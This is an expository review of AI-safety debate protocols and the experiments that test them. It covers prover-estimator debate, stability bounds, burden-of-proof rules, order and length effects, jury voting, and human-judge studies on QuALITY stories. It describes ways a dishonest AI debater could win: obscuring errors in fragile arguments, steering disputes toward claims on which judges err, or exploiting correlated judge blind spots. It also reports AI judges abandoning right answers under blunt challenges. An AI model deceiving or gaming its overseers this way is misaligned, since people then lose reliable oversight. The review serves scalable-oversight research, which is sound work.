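*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives a debate protocol for arguments short enough to write out. The honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the problem gets. For example, a person helping to train a system that drafts legal contracts could read the same small number of sentences from each contract, whether it has ten pages or a thousand.

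This requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a program, that means documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. A critic can then search the text for a faulty step instead of guessing where the answerer's unstated reasoning went wrong. But recursion was attractive mainly because nobody would have to write all this out.

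### Letting the critic give probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep recursion but no longer require the critic to find the error. In their *prover-estimator debate*, the critic estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the answerer has to show that these estimates are wrong.

Barnes and Christiano noticed that if debaters give probabilities and the more accurate side simply wins, the scoring rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater is closer whenever the claim is true, and so wins 98% of the time. Their solution was to score debaters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, which averages to 0.09 less.

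Prover-estimator debate uses a different payment and proceeds as follows:

1. The answerer gives its answer, and the critic gives a probability that the original claim is true.
2. The answerer says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
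4. The answerer picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with it.
5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

In the last round, the answerer gains

$$a\,(J-\hat p)$$

and the critic loses the same amount. Here $\hat p$ is the critic's probability, $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and $a$ is 1 if the answerer said the probability was too low, −1 if it said too high and 0 if it said about right. In earlier rounds, the protocol replaces $J$ with the result implied by the critic's own probabilities for the sub-claims. The answerer therefore also gains if it correctly predicts how the critic will contradict itself.

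Suppose an answerer supports a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which would have to be true. One is false, but neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. The answerer picks one and says that 90% is too low. If that sub-claim is checked directly, the answerer gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average it gains nothing. Obscuring the error no longer helps the answerer, because it can't find the error either.

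The critic has to state that exactly one sub-claim is false. Otherwise, ten sub-claims that each have a 90% chance of being true could be treated as independent. They would then all be true 35% of the time, so the original claim might well be right. Barnes and Christiano had run into the same problem, and they let debaters make their probabilities for one claim depend on the answers to earlier ones.

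An honest answerer can still win. Suppose the original claim is true and the critic gives it a probability of 0. The answerer objects that this is too low. If the critic then gives the sub-claims probabilities that imply the claim is true, it has contradicted itself and is penalized. Otherwise at least one of its new probabilities must be wrong, and the answerer challenges the worst one. The critic can only delay its loss, because the judge decides the last round. The amount at stake grows each round, so this loss outweighs whatever the critic gained earlier.

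One problem with narrowing the dispute is that it can shrink the critic's error. Suppose a true claim rests on 100 sub-claims, all true and all needed. The critic can say that the claim is certainly false because exactly one sub-claim is false, while giving each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. The critic is then wrong by 100 percentage points about the original claim but by only 1 point about each sub-claim. If the answerer splits one of those sub-claims into 100 more, the error can shrink to 0.01 points.

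Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. Suppose each sub-claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being judged wrongly, and the mistakes may be linked in any way. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$P(\text{wrong conclusion})\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that small errors about the sub-claims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims all being true, $\rho$ is 100.

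If the answerer can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even if it is right. The protocol can't distinguish such an answer from an obfuscated falsehood, so it rejects both to avoid accepting a falsehood. An honest answerer can often reduce the risk of being wrongly rejected by giving more evidence. If the answer is a program, for example, the answerer could provide many overlapping tests so that its argument doesn't depend on any one of them.

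The main theorem is that an honest answerer with a stable argument can secure an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ over $d$ rounds, whatever the critic does, as long as the answerer can answer every sub-claim correctly. For any answerer strategy, some critic can hold the average payoff to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions the answerer gets right. An answerer trained to maximize its payoff should therefore learn to answer correctly. The original preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in this theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper later, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

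The proof shows that a suitable critic exists, but training still has to produce one. The procedure in the proof can't be run in practice, because each step needs access to the true answers. The critic also has to be fitted to one particular answerer, so the paper recommends updating it several times for every update to the answerer. The bound on the critic's size contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and more than ten billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still reach the wrong verdict on any given one.

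### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, replace the probabilities with a simpler rule. The answerer splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic then either picks a sub-claim to pursue or objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If that objection is correct, the answerer loses immediately.

In their example, an answerer says that a statistical assumption is justified because most papers in the field support it. Both sides have agreed that a majority of sound papers would be enough. The answerer claims that two thirds of the papers are sound and support the assumption. If there is really no majority, at least one sixth of all the papers must be ones that the answerer has described falsely. The critic picks a paper at random from the two thirds, and its chance of finding a false one is at least

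$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14$$

By checking 11 papers, the critic has more than a 95% chance of finding a false one, even if it has no reason to suspect any particular paper.

Suppose the answerer says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. If even one of those 50 claims is false, there is no majority, but a critic who checks one at random has only a 2% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the critic would have to check 48 of the 50. The critic should instead object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

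This is an acceptable version of "there may be an error somewhere". The critic points out only that a single error would be enough, without claiming to know of one. Anyone can confirm this by counting, so nobody has to trust the critic's judgment or motives.

Li and colleagues measure an argument's sensitivity by its *fractional block sensitivity*, which they prove equals the $\rho$ in the stability condition. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is $\rho$. Using the weights that give this smallest sum, the critic picks one sub-claim at random, each with a probability equal to its weight divided by $\rho$. If the conclusion is wrong, the false sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1, so the critic picks a false one with a probability of at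 least $1/\rho$.

With 66 of 99 papers, it takes 17 false ones to lose the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and $\rho$ is about 3.9. If the argument also depended on one particular experiment being sound, that experiment would get a weight of 1. The total would rise to about 4.9, and the critic would check the experiment about 20% of the time.

Each sub-claim may need its own argument, so the debate continues for $d$ rounds until it reaches a claim that the judge can assess directly. In each round, the critic keeps following an error with a probability of at least $1/\rho$, so it catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$. A judge who checked everything would have to assess $q^d$ claims. The table shows the difference for a majority vote among 99 papers, with three rounds of arguments that all have the same structure. Checking everything would then mean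 assessing 970,299 claims.

| Papers said to support the claim | False ones if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds one | $\rho$ | $\rho^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | at least 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 59 |
| 60 of 99 | at least 11 | 18% | 5.5 | 162 |
| 55 of 99 | at least 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 of 99 | at least 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |

A developer therefore has to limit how sensitive an argument can be. A higher limit lets answerers make more arguments, but catching wrong answers then takes more debates. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, 191 debates give at least a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer.

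The protocol doesn't help with long chains of reasoning in which every step is necessary. A proof with 1,024 steps can be halved ten times, and each split has a $\rho$ of only 2. But $2^{10}$ is 1,024, so this saves nothing over checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check them, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

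### What the guarantees assume

Li and colleagues' protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. An honest answerer that can find a sufficiently insensitive argument and knows whether each sub-claim is true always wins. On every question, a wrong answer loses at least one debate in $\rho^d$ on average, whatever the answerer does. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy* for both sides, meaning that neither can do better by adapting to the other. The critic therefore doesn't have to be trained against a particular answerer. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, although they haven't trained any models with the protocol.

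They also prove that no protocol of this kind can work with far fewer assessments by the judge. Suppose the best available argument has a sensitivity of $\rho$ in each of $d$ rounds and the judge assesses $m$ of the claims at the bottom. The errors can then be placed so that the judge's chances of accepting a wrong answer and a right one differ by at most $m/\rho^d$, even if the judge sees the whole argument and has an honest critic to help. For $\rho=4$ and three rounds, a judge must assess at least 58 claims to accept right answers 95% of the time and reject wrong answers 95% of the time.

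The lower bound applies only if the judge is a *black box*, meaning that the protocol can use the judge's answers to questions but no knowledge of how the judge reaches them. In other areas of complexity theory, researchers have found much more powerful protocols by using such knowledge, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that this would work with people, since it would be like reading the code behind human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, studies protocols with no critic, in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, these work if the computation can tolerate errors in a small fraction of the judge's answers, or if the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

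The theory also treats the judge's verdict on a bottom-level claim as the truth, which is a more serious problem in practice. Real judges make mistakes, and repeating the debate many times gives them more chances to do so. If a judge is wrong about 1% of these claims, an honest answerer has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. The developer can then no longer reject an answer after one loss, and has to compare how often answers lose. In this example, a right answer would lose 1% of debates and a wrong one at least 2.5%, and telling these apart reliably would take several hundred debates. Running more debates will not correct a mistake that the judge always makes about a certain kind of claim.

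Both sides also have to agree in advance on how the sub-claims support the conclusion. If most papers in a field share a flaw in method that the judge can't see, random checks will confirm that the papers support the assumption, but the conclusion will still be wrong. The critic would need to challenge the majority rule itself, as Barnes and Christiano allowed when they let debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer. In the new protocol, a person has to approve the rule before the debate starts.

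The critic in this protocol also doesn't need to know the subject. It calculates the weights and picks at random, which a simple program could do for a majority vote. A critic that knows the field might instead choose the three papers most likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using the critic's ability to solve the problem.

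## Rules for the verdict: burden of proof, order of speaking and number of judges

A judge may be unable to settle a dispute even after the debate has narrowed it to one small claim. For example, a critic may object that a program will fail under heavy load when nobody has the machines to test this, and the answerer may have no reply. The judge still has to accept or reject the program, so the rules need a default for objections that nobody has confirmed or rebutted.

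### Who loses when nobody knows

Lawyers call this the burden of proof. Where it should fall depends on what the two possible errors cost. Let $p$ be the judge's probability that the answer is right after hearing everything, $C_A$ the cost of a false acceptance and $C_R$ the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the answer costs $(1-p)\,C_A$ on average and rejecting it costs $p\,C_R$, so the judge should accept only if

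$$p>\frac{C_A}{C_A+C_R}$$

If a false acceptance costs 3 and a false rejection costs 1, the answer needs more than a 75% chance of being right.

An unresolved objection changes $p$ like any other evidence. Suppose 20% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones draw an objection that nobody can settle, so such an objection has a weight of 2. If the answerer is right 90% of the time, an answer with an unresolved objection still has an 82% chance of being right, and the judge should accept it. If the answerer is right 80% of the time, the chance falls to 67%, and the judge should reject it. An answerer that is right only 70% of the time starts below the threshold, so the judge should reject its answers unless the debate produces evidence for them.

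The default also affects what the two sides learn to do. If every unresolved objection defeats the answer, a critic does best by raising objections that nobody can test. Prover-estimator debate accepts this risk, because it rejects even right answers that lack a stable argument. If unresolved objections never defeat the answer, an answerer does best by giving answers that nobody can test. The original instructions in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues accepted that risk by telling judges to demand a concrete failing input and to lean toward acceptance when in doubt. The rules could also divide the burden of proof. The critic would first have to say what the judge would find if the objection were sound, and where to look. After that, the answerer's failure to reply would count against the answer. No experiment described here has tested this version.

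Judges could also have a third option, such as passing the case to an expert. Suppose the penalties for errors are the same as before, the expert is always right, and using the expert adds a penalty of 0.5. The judge should then refer any answer with a chance of being right between 50% and 83%. Outside that range, the penalty for using the expert is larger than the expected penalty from the judge's errors.

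### Rewards and advice

A developer who uses verdicts as rewards may want a higher threshold for accepting an answer than a person who wants advice. A tenant who gets a wrong answer about a lease suffers for it once, but rewarding a wrong answer makes the answerer more likely to give similar answers to everyone later.

False rejections also do some damage in training. Many training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for other attempts, so a right answer that earns nothing becomes less likely in future. If the judge mostly rejects right answers of one kind, such as proofs that use an unfamiliar method, the answerer will learn to avoid that kind.

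Developers can also leave doubtful cases out of training, as the DeepSeekMath-V2 team did with some proofs, whereas the tenant needs to know what to do. But leaving cases out can encourage unclear answers. If a plainly wrong answer gets a below-average reward and an unclear one is left out, an answerer that can't find the right answer does better by being unclear.

### Keeping order, names and length out of the verdict

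A verdict should depend on what the two sides said, and several rules are meant to stop other things from affecting it. Researchers have measured some of these unwanted effects, but they have mostly adopted the rules as precautions, without running the same debates with and without them.

The order of speaking is one such effect, as an earlier study by Carro's group found that judges can favor the second speaker when debaters take turns. The group's 2026 experiment, in which people and AI models judged debates between two sides that each defended a fixed statement, therefore had both debaters write each turn at the same time, as did *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The group also showed each debate in both orders, which turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates.

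Judging each debate twice, with the speaking order swapped, cancels out order bias on average but doesn't make the judge more accurate. A judge who always sides with the last speaker will be right exactly half the time across the two orders, which looks neutral even though the judge has learned nothing from the debate. Comparing the two verdicts on each debate would be more useful. If they differ, the judge was responding to the order, and the developer could treat the case as unresolved.

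A critic has to see the answer before objecting to it, so the two sides must take turns, and the rules must specify who speaks last. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares training in which the critic speaks last with training in which the answerer may reply. The critic easily swayed a deliberately weakened judge. When the answerer could reply, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. A reply may therefore matter most when the judge can't assess the objection alone.

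A judge's view of an argument can also depend on whose name is on it, as Germani and Spitale showed by changing the source of a statement but not its text. The debaters' names are easy to hide, but their roles are harder. If the first debater chose its answer and the second had to defend a different one, a judge who knows who went first may defer to the first and dismiss every sound objection from the second. The developer can withhold the order, but the debaters may still reveal it, for example by arguing that the other side's answer looks like a reaction to theirs.

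Length limits stop one side from winning by writing more. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn, mainly to keep human judges' attention. Equal limits can still be unfair, because explaining an error often takes more words than making it, as in the iceberg debate.

A stricter rule would require each verdict to name the objection that decided it and say how the judge checked it. This is only a proposal, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) offers some indirect support. People judged debates in which one side's case contained a bias, such as verbosity, and explained their verdicts. The 13 whose explanations alluded to a bias sided with the biased debater 62% of the time, about as often as the 162 who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in the reasoning (64%). The 19 who pointed out a flaw in the reasoning did so 47% of the time. In a separate breakdown,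 judges who based their decision on inconsistencies chose the biased debater in 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for everyone else. Noticing a bias doesn't seem to help much unless the judge also finds a flaw in the argument. However, some of these groups are tiny, and nobody assigned the judges to look for flaws, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

A judge can also invent an explanation after reaching its verdict. The gpt-oss judge that accepted a faulty program wrote down a check whose result was the opposite of what the code did. The verdict should therefore include enough detail for another person to repeat the check, such as the input the judge tried or the clause it read.

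### Judges that give way

AI judges can also change their verdicts just because someone disagrees with them. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how much this depends on how the disagreement is presented. Eight models answered 300 multiple-choice questions sampled from each of five collections. For each model, the researchers selected questions on which another model had given a different answer, so that the original answer was right about half the time and the other answer was right the rest of the time.

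They then presented the other answer in several ways. In the conversational versions, a user challenged the model after it had answered. In the judge version, the model saw the question and both answers in a single message and picked the more accurate one. The table shows how often the models switched to the other answer, averaged over all eight models. The last column divides the second figure by the first, which measures how strongly a switch indicates that the original answer was wrong.

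| How the other answer was presented | Switched from a right answer | Switched from a wrong answer | Weight of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 1.8 |
| Formal challenge, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 1.9 |
| Formal challenge, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 1.5 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 1.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 1.2 |

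The bluntest challenge was the most effective at changing models' answers, even though it gave no reasons. It made models abandon three quarters of their right answers, so a model's change of answer was very weak evidence of which answer was right. Deference may not explain all of this effect. The formal challenges included a request to weigh the new information against the earlier analysis, while the blunt one, "The answer should be C", could easily be read as a correction from someone with the answer key.

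Seven of the eight models gave way more often to a full argument in conversation than to the same argument side by side. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% of its right answers in conversation and 43.4% side by side. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.5% and 13.4%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, with 26.8% and 35.7%. The models did respond somewhat to quality. In a sample of 319 cases, another AI model rated the challenger's reasoning slightly above the original when the challenge succeeded, and below it when the challenge failed. But when models gave way, they seldom apologized, and instead adjusted or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the new answer. A judge that does this will give a plausible explanation for any verdict it reaches.

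Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting the disagreement as an evaluation in a new session. This rule would be easy to adopt in a debate, since software can collect the two sides' statements and show them to a fresh copy of the judge. It wouldn't solve the problem, because models still switched away from 31% of their right answers when they saw both positions side by side. The models tested are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

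The experiment challenged each answer only once, so it measured assertiveness rather than persistence. Kim and Khashabi cite 2024 experiments by Philippe Laban and colleagues, in which disagreement without argument always lowered models' overall accuracy. The closest evidence about a judge who hears the same case repeatedly comes from the smaller Qwen pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested. Later speeches made that judge more accepting but no more accurate, although they could contain new arguments as well as repeated ones.

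Repeating an objection should not normally affect the verdict, because a critic can repeat itself whether or not it is right. Another proposal is to have software remove repeated objections before the judge reads the debate, and to let the critic return to a point only with a new quotation, input or calculation.

### How many judges

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several and follow the majority. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 65% of the time. With seven such judges, the majority is right 71% of the time.

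If each judge is right only 40% of the time and the judges err independently, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29%. When each judge is more likely to be fooled than not, adding judges makes the majority verdict less accurate.

Real judges do better on some questions than on others, and this variation matters more than their average accuracy. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Each judge's average is 60%, but a panel of seven is right only 66% of the time overall. On the bad third, the panel is right 3% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge. A dishonest answerer that learns which questions those are can win almost every time on them, so a bigger panel can make its task easier.

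Judges can also make the same mistakes on the same questions, in which case extra judges add almost nothing. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small AI models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-judge panels 89.61%. Three judges that accurate would have reached about 97% if their mistakes had been independent. When the judges debated each other, no group beat its strongest member, though the paper limits that result to one debate format and yes-or-no verdicts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems may make more correlated errors than people because they share weights, data and training methods. Carro and colleagues found that voting helped people but not AI judges, which partly fits this worry.

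The voting rule should also depend on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose three independent judges each accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 70% of the answers are right. An answer that wins two votes to one has an 83% chance of being right, which is enough if the threshold for acceptance is 75%. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold rises to 90%, and all three judges have to vote for the answer.

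Judges need not have equal votes. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes studying whether developers should weight people's judgments by confidence, pool them, or let people discuss an answer before rating it. Weighting could help a lot, since a judge who is right 90% of the time should outweigh five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time. But developers would need to know which judges are reliable, and a judge's stated confidence is a poor guide if a skilled debater can raise it.

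### Errors that the judges share

Voting can't correct an error that most of the judges make. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, proposed a different defense in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which. The critic may declare human answers unreliable on up to that fraction of all possible questions. If the debate puts one of those questions to the human judge, the critic can replace the judge's answer with any answer it likes.

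Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and questions about medieval tenancy law make up 0.5% of all questions. The critic can then mark every one of them. An answerer whose case depends on the judge's views about that law will lose, but one with enough other evidence can still win. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the answerer can win exactly when it has an argument that would survive errors in any set of questions making up at most $\varepsilon$ of the total. This is a heavy burden of proof, and an answerer with a right answer can lose because the best argument for it is too fragile.

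A list of every marked question would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of the critic, as in cross-examination, and asking it whether it would mark each question as it comes up. Software resets the copy after every question, and the developer tests it on randomly drawn questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. Irving acknowledges that the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

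The harder problem is deciding what "a small fraction of questions" means. It could mean a fraction of the questions people normally answer, or of the questions trained debaters put to them. These may be very different, because debaters might steer every dispute toward unusual questions. People could then be right about 99% of ordinary questions and wrong about most of the questions they face as judges. Developers can observe which questions the debates produce, but they would still have to assume that people usually answer them correctly.

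Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how to measure $\varepsilon$ for questions whose true answers nobody knows. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers to compare with. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the method can tolerate, but not how much people make.

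Dai also worried that the critic could cheat within the limit, because the questions that matter to one dispute might be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. In a dispute about a lease, for example, the critic could mark every question about that lease and rewrite the judge's answers to them. Dai asked whether the critic chooses what to mark after seeing the main question. If it does, an honest answerer would have trouble winning any dispute in which it couldn't prove its answer without the judge.

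In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata address the same weakness. Carro and colleagues summarize the paper as arguing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Because debaters in a recursive protocol help choose the claim that the judge finally decides, they can steer the dispute toward one the judge is likely to get wrong. The paper is concerned with the worst such case, so a judge's average accuracy offers little reassurance.

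A diverse jury leaves a debater fewer claims on which it can win a wrong verdict. Suppose each judge is wrong about 100 of 10,000 claims. A debater facing one judge can exploit any of those 100. With three judges whose errors are independent, a majority will be wrong on only about 3 claims, but if the judges all have the same blind spot, the number is still 100. Even 3 may be enough for a debater that can search all 10,000, so a jury that works well on randomly chosen claims could still fail against a determined opponent.

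Extra judges also can't supply knowledge that all of them lack. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with biased judgment, contested values, limited attention and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. A larger jury has more attention and may balance out some individual biases, but a hundred people who don't understand displacement can all be misled by the same argument about an iceberg.

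Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury but didn't test them against debaters searching for the juries' blind spots. Their debaters defended fixed statements, so the experiment measured the juries' average performance. The researchers say that worst-case performance remains to be tested.

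## Human judges who cannot see the source text

To test whether debate helps people supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, experimenters need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. The experimenters must also know the right answers. Four studies published between 2022 and 2024 met both requirements by having people or AI models argue about a long story that the judge had little or no chance to read.

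The stories come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. From the four options for each question, the experimenters keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and assign one side to argue for each. The later two studies used only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all readers got right with unlimited time. General knowledge is little help with an invented plot, and in one study judges began 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

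### Two studies in which arguments didn't help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer read a story and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. Whenever a judge chose that answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

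The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the whole story, so the text wasn't completely hidden from them. Some questions came with the story alone, some with the story and the writers' quotations, and some with the story, quotations and arguments. Judges were more accurate with the quotations, but adding the arguments didn't help further. About half the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

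Judges were also slightly more likely to pick an answer with a longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. In a survey of 91 of the judges, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading. These 21 judges did no worse than those who read the arguments.

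The writers in this study never saw each other's work, so they could not object to each other's arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid professional writers to attack the existing arguments, again with quotations. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a group of 32, gave one verdict after reading the original arguments and another after reading the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each verdict and could look at the story. For comparison, they also judged questions with the quotations but no arguments.

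The counter-arguments made no significant difference. After both rounds, judges who saw the arguments were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time and abstained on the rest. Judges who saw only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges scored best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges became more cautious, but the arguments still didn't help. Judges were right 64.7% of the time and wrong 13.3% with the arguments, compared with right 66.7% and wrong 13.7% without them.

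One of the published examples shows how little a judge may gain from hearing both sides object. The question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. The objection to the wrong answer was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The objection to the right answer was that the argument for it was "deceptive" because it left out the masters' ill intent. Only the first objection gives a reason to reject the answer it targets, but a judge can't confirm it from a quotation and would have to search the story.

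### Debaters who had to keep answering

Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University, including some of the same researchers, changed several things at once for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges now saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging. They were 12 members of the university's debate team, six of the researchers, and a student with six years of experience in Jewish legal argument.

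Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software confirmed was genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from dragging out the debate until they have read most of the story.

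Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimate that mistakes in the questions limit accuracy to about 92.5%. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

The average score in consultancy was −1.24. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, so the average judge would have done better by not talking to the consultant. Judges were often right, but they lost a lot of points when they were confidently wrong. A judge who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores −4.3 before any deduction for length. The average score in debate was −0.89, only slightly better than the −1 for stopping immediately.

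The 10-point difference in accuracy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers introduced consultancy months after they started collecting debates, so the two groups of sessions had different mixes of judges and debaters. The difference remained just significant when they adjusted for who was judging.

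They ran the same comparison with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right more often when, as a consultant, it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). It was also a poor debater, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted.

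### More persuasive AI debaters

A few months later, Akbir Khan and colleagues got a positive result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, which hadn't read the story, picked the version it rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Consultants could use 300 words, so judges read about as much in either format.

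The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed with the others and explained their verdicts well. They didn't use the right answers to choose judges, because no such answers would exist when supervising a system that knows more than anyone else. On 47 questions, judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but on a different set of 24 questions, so the 28-point difference between debate and this baseline is approximate.

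Judges also had a reasonable idea of which verdicts to trust. Excluding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the verdicts and raised accuracy to 94%. Combining the verdicts of several judges, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

The title refers to a tournament among 20 debaters, which were versions of four AI models with different amounts of selection or revision of their arguments. An AI judge decided the matches, and the researchers gave each debater Elo ratings, as in chess. In debates between two copies of the same model, the judge's accuracy depends on how much better that model is at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones:

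$$P(\text{right verdict})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_C-E_I)/400}}$$

Here $E_C$ is the model's rating when it defends the correct answer and $E_I$ its rating when it defends the incorrect one. If the two are equal, the judge is right half the time, however persuasive the model is. If $E_C$ is 200 points higher, the judge is right 76% of the time. Debaters that were more persuasive overall had a larger advantage when defending the correct answer, and AI judges were more accurate when listening to them. The effect was reversed for consultants, who had no opponent to contradict them. As they became more persuasive, they improved most at defending wrong answers.

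The evidence from human judges is more limited. The researchers gave them debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, on 32 other questions. Judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where their accuracy was 86% to 92%. That fits the result with AI judges, but the questions were different. Human judges were also about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, although AI judges had rated Claude 2.1 high enough that it would be expected to win about 69% of debates against GPT-3.5. The arguments that persuade an AI judge may therefore differ from those that persuade people.

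The AI debaters in these studies are older models, much weaker than current ones. GPT-4's failure and GPT-4 Turbo's success came within a few months of each other, so neither result is a good guide to how debate would work with current models. Khan and colleagues also point out that developers had trained the models in their study to be honest, and that the results may not carry over to a model that is trying to deceive.

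### What changed between the studies

The studies differ in so many ways that we can't simply credit debate for the later successes.

| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study | Human debaters | AI debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What judges could read | Whole story, 90 seconds | Whole story, 5 minutes per verdict | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Who argued | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly student debaters | GPT-4 Turbo |
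| Replies | None | One | Until the judge stopped | Three rounds in total |
| Judge could ask questions | No | No | Yes | In half the formats |
| Main comparison | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | One side arguing alone | One side arguing alone |
| Effect on accuracy | None found | None found | 84% against 74% | 88% against 78% |

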